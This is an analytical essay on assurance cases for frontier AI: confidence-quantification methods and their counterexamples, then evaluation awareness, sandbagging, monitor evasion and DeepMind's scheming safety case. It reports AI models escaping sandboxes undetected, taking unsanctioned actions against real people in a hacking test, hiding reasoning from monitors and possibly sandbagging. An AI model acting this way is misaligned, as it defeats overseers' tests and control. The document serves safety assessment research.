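| Cumulative | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | Assessor states the dependence |
| Partitioned | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 | Parts do not overlap |
| Contained | max(0.9, 0.85, 0.8) | 0.9 | One subclaim covers the others |
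| Diverse | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 | Doubts are independent |

The doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150, without any change in the three main inputs. This affects any risk calculated from the result. With the yearly risks from the earlier catastrophe example (one in ten million if the argument is right, one in a thousand if it is wrong), a doubt of 0.3% gives an overall risk of about three in a million, and a doubt of 45% gives about 450 in a million. A developer who wants a good score has an obvious reason to describe subclaims as diverse, so reviewers should probably examine that description more closely than the individual percentages. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying different assumptions about dependence and investigating further if the result changes much.

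### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

Some arguments have dependencies that fit none of the four cases. A Bayesian network represents them as a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to the ones it influences. In the software-testing example from the previous section, the specification influences both the program and the oracle that checks its output. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the oracle has a 95% chance of being right if the specification is right, but only 2% if the specification is wrong. The program is also more likely to be faulty when the specification is wrong. The network can account for an error in the specification causing errors in both the program and the oracle, which multiplying their separate probabilities would miss.

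A Bayesian network requires more numbers. The basic network covers whether the specification, the program and the oracle are right, and whether the tests pass. An assessor needs nine probabilities for this one step of an argument: one for the specification, two each for the program and the oracle, and four for the test result, which depends on both. Software cannot work out the network's arrows from an ordinary assurance case, because the case does not show which subclaims influence each other. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend Bayesian networks only for steps with complicated dependencies.

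In ordinary probability, 70% confidence in a claim means 30% confidence that it is false. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some of that 30% undecided. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reproduces an example from a method by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee. The claim is that a hazard's probability is below one in a million. The evidence is a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and a set of test results.

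| | Sufficient | Insufficient | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Test results | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

To combine them, the assessor adds up the cases where at least one item is sufficient and the other does not contradict it: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. The items conflict when one is sufficient and the other insufficient, and these cases total 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. Dempster's rule discards this conflict and divides everything else by the remaining 0.81, so 0.66 becomes 0.815.

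A safety reviewer might well be most interested in the 0.19 that the rule discards. The rule also assumes that the items are independent, and Ayoub and colleagues acknowledged that evidence in safety arguments often is not. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which give different results. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory is better suited to weighing evidence than to the logical steps above it, and they do not use it in Assurance 2.0.

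Both approaches take a lot of work in a large case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) counts the inputs for one method of each kind. The Bayesian method needs two numbers for every item in the argument. The Dempster-Shafer method needs four for each item at the bottom and three for each item above. A real industrial case can have around 500 items, so an assessor would have to supply about 1,000 numbers for the Bayesian method or between 1,500 and 2,000 for the Dempster-Shafer method, and someone would then have to review them.

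### Twelve proposals and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages. They first tried to reproduce each proposal's own example, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed sensible. They found counterexamples for nine proposals. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for variation, so the lack of counterexamples does not show that these three methods are sound.

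One counterexample uses the method of Ayoub and colleagues. A system has 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, the evidence that engineers have eliminated it has a sufficiency of 0.8. The last hazard is the one in the table above, at 0.815. The method gives all the hazards equal weight, so the sufficiency of the whole argument is

(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose the evidence for one of the 20 turns out to be nearly worthless. Its sufficiency falls to 0.05, and its insufficiency rises to 0.9. The result is

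(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The method still accepts the argument, because 0.765 is far above the undecided share of 0.096. But one uncontrolled hazard may be enough to cause an accident. Engineers who saw such a result for one hazard would investigate it, though someone who looked only at the total might miss it. Graydon and Holloway found that six of the twelve proposals allowed good evidence to hide missing or contrary evidence in this way.

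Another counterexample concerns a Bayesian network that Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng proposed in 2012. The claim is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, and confidence that they have done so is 90%. The network also includes confidence that the list of hazards is complete, set at 85% in the original example.

| Confidence that the list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
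|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

Someone who is almost certain that the list is missing a hazard should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. The figures follow the formula 0.9 × (1 − 0.04q), where q is the chance that the list is incomplete, so the network's settings let an incomplete list reduce confidence by at most 4%. The network's designers had called the relevant table "very arbitrary" and said that experts should discuss it, so better settings might have avoided this result, but nothing in the mathematics showed that the settings were bad.

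Some of the methods also gave different answers when engineers divided the same hazards differently. Suppose an argument has two equally weighted subclaims, one at 95% confidence and one at 50%, for an average of 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger subclaim into ten and gives each part 95%, the equally weighted average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence about the system.

A method could survive a few strange results if it usually worked. The larger complaint in Graydon and Holloway is that hardly anyone had tested whether the methods work. Most papers offered one example with a plausible answer. Only two proposals had any empirical support:

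- Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students assess short arguments. The students' answers typically differed from the method's by about one category on a five-point scale, and their own repeated answers varied by about as much. But the researchers used the same experiment to set the method's parameters and to test it.
- Nair and colleagues gave a presentation of their method to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. The other eight were neutral. None of this measured whether the assessments were in fact more accurate.

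Graydon and Holloway suggest three better tests. Different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar results too. And over time, systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. The last test is the most convincing but the hardest to run, since accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

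They see a risk that, until someone runs such tests, people will trust a precise-looking number more than a verbal judgement with equally little support. They also note that few of the proposals include guidance on what to do with the result. A reader who learns that confidence is 80% still doesn't know whether that is high enough to put the system into service.

### The 2025 reply

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these counterexamples, mainly because nobody calculates a probability until reviewers have judged the argument sound. In the example with 21 hazards, reviewers would not accept a subclaim that had almost no support, so the developers would have to correct the assurance case before anyone calculated an average.

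Their method handles the incomplete list of hazards by treating completeness as a sideclaim and multiplying by the confidence in it. If the two hazards together give 90% and the sideclaim is at 85%, the result is 76.5%. With the sideclaim at 99.9% the result is 89.9%, and at 0.1% it is 0.09%, though reviewers should have rejected the case long before that point. These figures are much more sensible than the ones in the table.

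They think the objection about splitting subclaims is contrived, because a partition should follow natural divisions in the system and smaller pieces of evidence should receive less confidence. If a developer divides one test campaign into ten, each part supports less than the whole did, so the average should not jump to 90.9%. This reply is fair when the parts share one body of evidence, but it depends on assessors lowering their figures. The weights are a better safeguard. If the original subclaim had half the weight, its ten parts should share that half, so the average stays at 72.5% even if each part keeps its 95%.

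The reply deals well with subclaims that reviewers reject, but less well with those they accept reluctantly. Suppose an argument has 20 equally weighted subclaims at 95% and one at 60%, all of which the reviewers have judged to be true. The average is 93.3%, compared with 95% if all 21 were equally strong. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the probabilities to draw attention to weak subclaims, but someone who reads only the top figure, and not all 21, would miss the 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using the old product and sum of doubts as supplementary warnings, since a weak subclaim changes both sharply.

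The reply also does not meet the demand for validation. A method can avoid every known counterexample and still give figures that don't correspond to how often claims are true. The December 2025 report supports its formulas with derivations and invented examples, and describes the probabilities in its Bayesian network as "plucked from the air". It does not test whether two assessors would choose the same formula for the same argument, or whether high-scoring systems are safer. Assessors may still adjust each step by a factor they choose themselves.

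Bloomfield and Rushby make fairly modest claims for the figures, recommending them for comparing arguments, finding weak points, and deciding how much effort to save on less critical parts of a system. The last use is of limited help to a frontier AI developer whose main concern is catastrophe. Comparisons are safer when the method stays the same. If one assessor uses the same formulas before and after a developer improves a test, the change in the figure may be informative even when neither figure is believable by itself. Comparing two companies is much harder when their assessors made different choices.

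### What practitioners think of the numbers

Most people who write and review assurance cases don't use such calculations. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from industries such as cars, defence, aviation and rail, with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 had used review to gain confidence in a case, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists, but only 2 had used a quantitative method on a real system.

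Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, two had no opinion, and the views of the other three were unclear. Several doubted that the methods work, or that anyone can reliably turn a complicated judgement into a number. Some thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". One participant asked whom to trust if two assessors put in quite different figures. Another imagined telling a regulator that a system was safe with 86% confidence and then having to prove the 86%.

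The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not represent the whole field. The negative opinions came mostly from people who knew of the methods but had not used them on real systems. Of the two participants who had used them on real systems, one was in favour and the other's view was unclear. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners don't trust these methods, but much weaker evidence that the methods fail.

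Seventeen of the practitioners said that assessing confidence had helped their past projects, and 16 thought it should be mandatory or at least recommended. They also had complaints about the qualitative methods, including that nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters.

The one supporter of quantification had found that experts give more useful answers when they react to a figure, even an arbitrary one, than when they have to produce one from nothing. After several releases with conventional safety cases, this person's organisation wrote doubts into them for the first time and found about 25 new problems. The supporter evidently saw no conflict between using probabilities and listing doubts.

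### Fifty copies of a language model

Someone has to supply the figures at the bottom of an argument, and human experts often disagree. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with a language model. They adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel gives estimates, sees a summary of everyone's answers, and revises its estimates over several rounds. Their panel was 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, told to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. They stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. They gave more weight in the final figure to instances whose answers had stayed consistent.

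They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions were posted after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the answers could not have been in its training data. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the human forecasters, and on these questions they were better calibrated. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) The panel's instances also tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong, though this fell just short of statistical significance.

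The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber-misuse template was true. It estimated 62% to 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the possibility that models scheme and resist fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points, which they considered an advantage over human panels.

Repeatability is necessary but easy to achieve. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method is perfectly repeatable if it always reports medium confidence. All 50 "experts" were the same model with the same training, so a mistaken belief about AI safety would be a defeater shared by the entire panel. Asking the model to play an economist doesn't give it an economist's separate experience.

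GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and current models are far more capable. A new panel would probably forecast better and could read the evidence in the safety case, so the old estimates, including the 19% for scheming, should carry little weight now. But the test would still be limited, because a forecasting question has a deadline and a definite answer. One of the defeaters was that cyber risks "may outpace monitoring", and it is hard to say what event would show whether this was true.

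A hundred questions are also too few to test the level of confidence that safety claims need. Suppose a panel assigned 99.3% confidence to each of 100 independent claims, and all of them were true. A panel that was wrong 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. To rule out an error rate above 0.7% with 95% statistical confidence, the panel would need to get about 427 claims right in a row, and those claims would have to resemble the ones in the safety case.

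Barrett and colleagues suggest having human experts correct language models' estimates using recent information and knowledge of the field. This would give the experts a figure to react to, as the one practitioner who supported quantification recommended. But the final answer could then depend on the model's initial figure, so it would be worth asking some of the experts for their own estimates before showing them the model's.

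## The kinds of evidence about AI models and what defeats each

For conventional software, engineers can support the lowest claims in an assurance case with proofs, code reviews and long records of operation. Developers of AI models rely mostly on the six kinds of evidence in this table. Each kind supports a claim only if a sideclaim holds, and the strongest defeater is usually a reason to doubt that sideclaim.

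| Evidence | What it measures | Claim it supports | Sideclaim | Strongest defeater | What would refute the defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Which tasks the model completes | The model cannot cause the harm | A model that fails the tasks lacks the ability | The model is sandbagging | The model still fails after training on similar tasks |
| Behavioural alignment tests | What the model does in staged situations | The model will not choose to cause harm | It behaves the same way in real use | It recognises tests and behaves better in them | Its behaviour stays the same whatever it believes about being tested |
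| Red-teaming | How much effort skilled attackers need | The safeguards will hold | Real attackers are no better than the red team | Real attackers have more time or better ideas | Long outside searches and real attacks also fail |
| Interpretability findings | Activity inside the network | The model has no hidden aims | The tools would detect such aims | The tools miss or mislabel what matters | Researchers find flaws that others secretly planted |
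| Records of training and development | Data, rewards and behaviour during training | Training did not produce harmful aims | People can predict what training produces | Training had effects that nobody intended | Researchers repeatedly predict such effects correctly |
| Monitoring after release | Actions, reasoning and incidents in use | The system is operating safely | Monitors see and recognise serious misconduct | Some misconduct leaves no visible sign | Monitors catch staged incidents, and the logs are complete |

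### From results to claims

A capability test supports an inability claim only if the model fails it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release in June. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

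METR (2026) relied mainly on trends and information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Evidence supplied by a company needs a further sideclaim that the information is accurate and complete, which an outsider can only partly check.

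Testers can also measure what people achieve with a model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a biology trial from the system card for Mythos 5.2, the report Anthropic published with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no participant's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but asks what number would have reached it. Unless the developer states beforehand what result would reach the threshold, no result can clearly defeat the claim that the model falls below it.

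Red-teaming measures how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards, so it cannot show that they have no flaws. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system they tested remained vulnerable. If an expert has a one in ten chance of success per hour and ordinary attackers are a hundred times less effective, a thousand ordinary attackers trying for an hour each would still succeed about once on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and the value of that result depends on who searched and for how long.

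When interpretability researchers find no flaw in a model, their tools may likewise have missed one. They can estimate how much their tools miss by training a flaw into a copy of a model and asking colleagues to find it without telling them what it is. This is the same check as planting flaws in a copy of an assurance case, and it has the same limit, since a flaw trained in deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

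Monitoring depends on having the right logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which a model had gained access to real outside systems. While gathering material for METR, staff found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity. The second search is much better evidence than the first, although it could still have missed incidents because of a blind spot that Claude models share.

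A monitor may also have complete logs and still fail to recognise misconduct. AISI tested this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site ifeng gives some of the figures in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A monitor that saw only actions, not reasoning, watched models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

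### Evaluation awareness

In one AISI alignment evaluation, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation. This is a serious defeater for the evaluation's result, but the figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved differently. A model can consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

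It also matters how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If that figure were also 96%, and the suspicion were equally strong, it would give little reason to expect better behaviour in tests than elsewhere. The problem comes from the difference between the two settings. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs when it suspects a test and once in 50 when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs and 10% of real ones, the rates are

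Tests: 0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.02 ≈ 0.18%

Real use: 0.10 × 0.001 + 0.90 × 0.02 ≈ 1.8%

The testers would underestimate the problem by a factor of ten.

Testers could instead discard every run in which the model raised the possibility of a test, but this leaves little evidence. After 1,000 clean runs, they can say with 95% statistical confidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such runs. If only 40 runs remain, the limit rises to about 7%. Those 40 may also be unusual, perhaps because they were short or gave the model little opportunity to misbehave.

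A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best earlier model AISI tested had managed only problems that would take six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

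Anthropic looks inside the model for signs that it suspects a test. As cheema describes the method, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This figure is closer to what a safety case needs than the 96%, which comes from a different test, because it concerns influence on behaviour. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of that influence. The alignment results would be misleading if recognising a test led the model to refrain from sabotage, but not if it only led the model to mention the test in its answer.

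In July, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. More clean runs of the same exercise would not settle this, because we would expect them under either explanation.

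Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the model thought nobody real could get hurt. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that mistakes real surroundings for simulated ones is dangerous.

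The best way to refute the defeater is to vary whether the model recognises that it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Testers can make the setting more realistic, since inconsistent data or tool responses can give a test away (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Interpretability researchers can try to suppress the internal activity that accompanies recognition of a test, then run the test again. If behaviour hardly changes, this supports the sideclaim that tests predict real use, although the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activity or more than they intended.

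### Sandbagging

Evaluation awareness makes a model look better behaved than it is, and sandbagging makes it look less able. The two often occur together, because a model has to recognise a capability test to fail it selectively. But a model could also underperform in ordinary work. In its August risk report, Anthropic considers "diffuse sandbagging", roughly meaning poor work spread over many tasks, such as safety research, where no single bad result stands out. A model could do this without distinguishing a test from real use.

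Fine-tuning on worked solutions is the best check for most capability tests, but testers will have fewer good solutions to train on as models approach tasks that no human can do. Those are also the tasks for which a hidden ability would matter most.

Ordinary use gives some evidence about a model's abilities that is independent of tests. A model would have difficulty hiding general programming skill, because training rewards it for writing good code and customers notice when it doesn't. A claim that a model cannot program therefore has support from outside the tests, which a claim that it cannot help to design a weapon may lack because few customers have a legitimate reason to try.

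A trend across models can also provide evidence against sandbagging. METR found that Mythos 5's results were consistent with a roughly normal advance on earlier models. A model that hid most of its ability would probably have fallen well below the trend. The trend is weaker evidence if the model hides only one narrow skill, or if earlier models sandbagged by a similar amount.

### What escapes the shared defeater

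These doubts apply to any evidence that would be the same whether it came from a safe model or from a dangerous model that recognises every test and tries to pass.

Even when the evidence looks independent, passing more tests stops raising confidence if one reason could explain every pass, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. Running more scenarios or bringing in a second testing organisation does not rule this out. AISI and METR are separate from Anthropic, which protects against some mistakes and conflicts of interest, but a model that recognises Anthropic's tests may recognise theirs too. Reading the model's reasoning does not rule it out either if the model can omit its suspicions.

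Interpretability researchers do not have to take the model's answers at face value, but they usually examine the model while it responds to test prompts. If a harmful plan forms only in real use, their readings may contain no trace of it. Monitoring after release covers real use, but the monitor may fail to recognise some misconduct.

Training records depend least on the model's behavior, because staff can list the data and rewards they used without asking the model anything. Drawing a conclusion about the finished model from those records is harder. Anthropic supports its claim that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four subclaims. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with adversarially designed training processes, and the particular training these models received, each make it only "somewhat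 unlikely". So Anthropic considers the evidence about training weaker, though it seems to depend least on alignment tests. Some of the experience with earlier models presumably came from tests with the same weakness as the current alignment assessment, so it may not be fully separate evidence.

### Why a network has no "fault-free" prior

Conservative Bayesian inference helps only engineers who already have good reason to think that the software has no relevant faults. That reason can come from a precise specification, a readable design, and experience with similar products. Training, rather than a designer, sets the individual parameters of a neural network, adjusting them until the network's outputs score well. No specification covers every conversation and determines which answers would be faults.

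*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that training language models to suppress harmful output is bound to be imperfect because there are "huge numbers of individually rare defects". On this view, the probability that a language model has no faults is close to zero. If the prior probability of no faults is 0.01, a system with a clean record has, in the worst case, an 18% chance of running for as long again without failure, compared with 97% if the prior is 0.9. With a prior of zero, there is no guarantee.

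A developer could claim more narrowly that the network lacks one kind of fault, such as a persistent hidden aim. Anthropic's claim about misalignment is of this type. A strong prior for it would be useful but has little support, because an AI developer has only a few generations of models to draw on, and nobody has established that any of them had no hidden aim. Such estimates can also change quickly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

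### Evidence that expires

METR (2026) recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, using an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic released the model 47 days later. By then, METR had published an assessment based on much more internal information, and it refers readers to that assessment for its broader view. The September observations still accurately describe the snapshot, but to apply them to the released model, a developer needs a sideclaim that nothing relevant changed between the two.

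A company needs the same sideclaim when it carries a conclusion over to a new model. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the "low" rating for misalignment risk from its August risk report. The system card supports part of this by saying that the model's ability to do AI research is at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1. But the risk report warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If a developer is 95% sure at each of three updates that nothing important has changed, and the doubts are independent, its confidence that the original evidence still applies falls to 86%.

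New tools can have the same effect without any change to the network. A model that fails a task from memory may succeed with a browser, a place to store notes or a way to run code. The old result is still true, but it no longer supports the claim about the system in use.

A change of setting affects some kinds of evidence more than others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A test of the underlying model's abilities can therefore apply to both products, but a red-teaming result for Fable's safeguards does not apply to Mythos, which is available only to customers Anthropic approves.

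Some of these changes are deliberate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that situational awareness, and some of the skills behind stealth, also make an AI product more useful. A developer may therefore be working to add abilities that its safety case relies on the model lacking. The paper recommends that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Gohar and colleagues suggest something similar for each defeater, which they would link to a version of the system and store with a record of what should prompt someone to re-examine it. The 45% figure from AISI's sandbox test would be a good reason to re-examine a claim about monitoring, because a monitor that worked well on last year's model may miss much more from a new one.

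### Trust the surroundings or trust the model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) respond to these problems by placing as little trust as possible in the AI component. They surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that check or limit what it does. Several layers of protection should ensure that no single failure causes an accident. In their 2025 paper, they describe the aim as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI" and urge developers to stop trying to align models.

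The best argument for this view is that evidence about a guard need not depend on the model's cooperation. An agent with no connection to the outside world cannot send a company's files to a stranger, whether or not it recognises tests, and engineers can inspect the connection directly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare relying on adjustments to the model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They also argue that hazards lie in a system's environment, so it makes little sense to call a component safe by itself. The American aviation regulator, for example, certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a particular aircraft.

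Guards fail too. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. This was a failure of the environment, but of a kind engineers know how to look for. AISI (2026) drew a similar lesson from its own incident, writing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

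The main objection is that many uses of a general-purpose model have no simple guard, so the guard will probably contain AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and want AI checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. This standard is hard to meet when the monitored model is among the most capable available. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

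Bloomfield and Rushby also wrote in October 2025 that human-level general intelligence was remote and that policy should concentrate on nearer harms. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby's forecast now looks much too confident. The case for guards doesn't depend on that forecast, but more capable models make good guards more necessary and harder to build.

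The rival view is that evidence about the model itself can be the main support for the safety claim. The best argument is that a model is used in thousands of products whose surroundings its developer never sees. If the developer can show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or reliably refuses to use it, that protection applies wherever the model is used. A developer can also study a model in ways that aren't possible with a human employee, by rerunning the same situation many times, examining its internal activity and keeping a full record of its training. And if a model helps to write the code for its own safeguards, confidence in them depends partly on confidence in the model anyway.

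One objection is that this evidence is weakest for the most capable models. Capability tests may no longer set an upper limit on what these models can do, and the models may behave well in alignment tests because they recognise that they are being tested. Interpretability and training records could fill the gap, but no theory of either is yet strong enough to justify high confidence that a model is safe from a clean result. Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem". That overstates the evidence, which shows only that nobody has a reliable solution.

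For a narrow use with a simple guard, the dependability view seems clearly better. For a general-purpose agent, developers need both kinds of evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call work on improving models "welcome and necessary", though insufficient. But the two kinds of protection can fail together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is severely misaligned despite passing its tests, and that safeguards would stop 80% of misaligned models from causing a catastrophe. Multiplying the chances of failure gives a risk of 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%. However, a misaligned model that has passed every test is probably better than most at avoiding detection. If safeguards would stop only 40% of such models, the risk is 0.6%. Anthropic appears to allow for this. It says safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain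 contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown.

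## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They concluded that it was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They did not try to show that the model was aligned. Instead, they made an inability argument:

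1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the best humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth here is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant facts about one's own deployment and use them. Phuong and colleagues argued that a model would need stealth because oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over a company. If a model receives at least as much oversight, it would need the skill of those few humans. For situational awareness, they cited what they described as expert consensus.

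They supported the second premise with five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking company rules, as long as an overseer doesn't catch it. In a typical awareness test, the model can finish its task only if it notices that a configuration file is restricting it and edits the file. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model solved two of the stealth tests and two of the awareness tests, and it failed all 50 attempts on eight of the awareness tests. With 95% statistical confidence, fifty failures in a row show only that the model succeeds on fewer than about 6% of attempts.

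### What the "and" and the "or" do

The "and" makes the first premise harder to defend, because a single example of severe harm without one of the abilities would refute it. But the "or" makes the second premise easier to defend, since the model has to lack only one of them. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the reader can be 96% sure that it lacks at least one.

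The doubts may not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has both abilities and is sandbagging on both sets of tests. To keep each doubt at 20%, each ability must have a one in nine chance of being present when the model is not sandbagging. The chance that it has both is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

and confidence that it lacks at least one falls from 96% to 89%.

The first premise also contains two claims, that stealth is necessary and that awareness is necessary. If the model lacks either ability, the claim that this ability is necessary is enough for the conclusion, so the case is an argument with two legs. If the reader is 90% sure that each ability is necessary, each leg provides 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% confidence, and two independent legs provide 1 − 0.28² = 92%. A critic who refutes one leg reduces confidence to 72%.

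Phuong and colleagues listed many possible defeaters themselves:

- A model may act faster than its overseers, have more opportunities than any employee, or write code that human reviewers cannot follow.
- Oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of staff, because there is too much AI-generated code to review or because strong oversight costs money.
- The tests may be too hard or too specific to reveal much about real sabotage.
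- The model may have failed because of sandbagging, evaluation awareness or poor tools.
- The human scores used for comparison came from very few people and were noisy.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists 20 defeaters and notes that DeepMind had already identified ten of them. The reviewers and DeepMind disagree mainly about how to handle the defeaters. DeepMind thought its case would hold for the near future despite them. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to refute defeaters or to assess and openly accept their risks, and the reviewers found that DeepMind had done neither.

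### How the review worked
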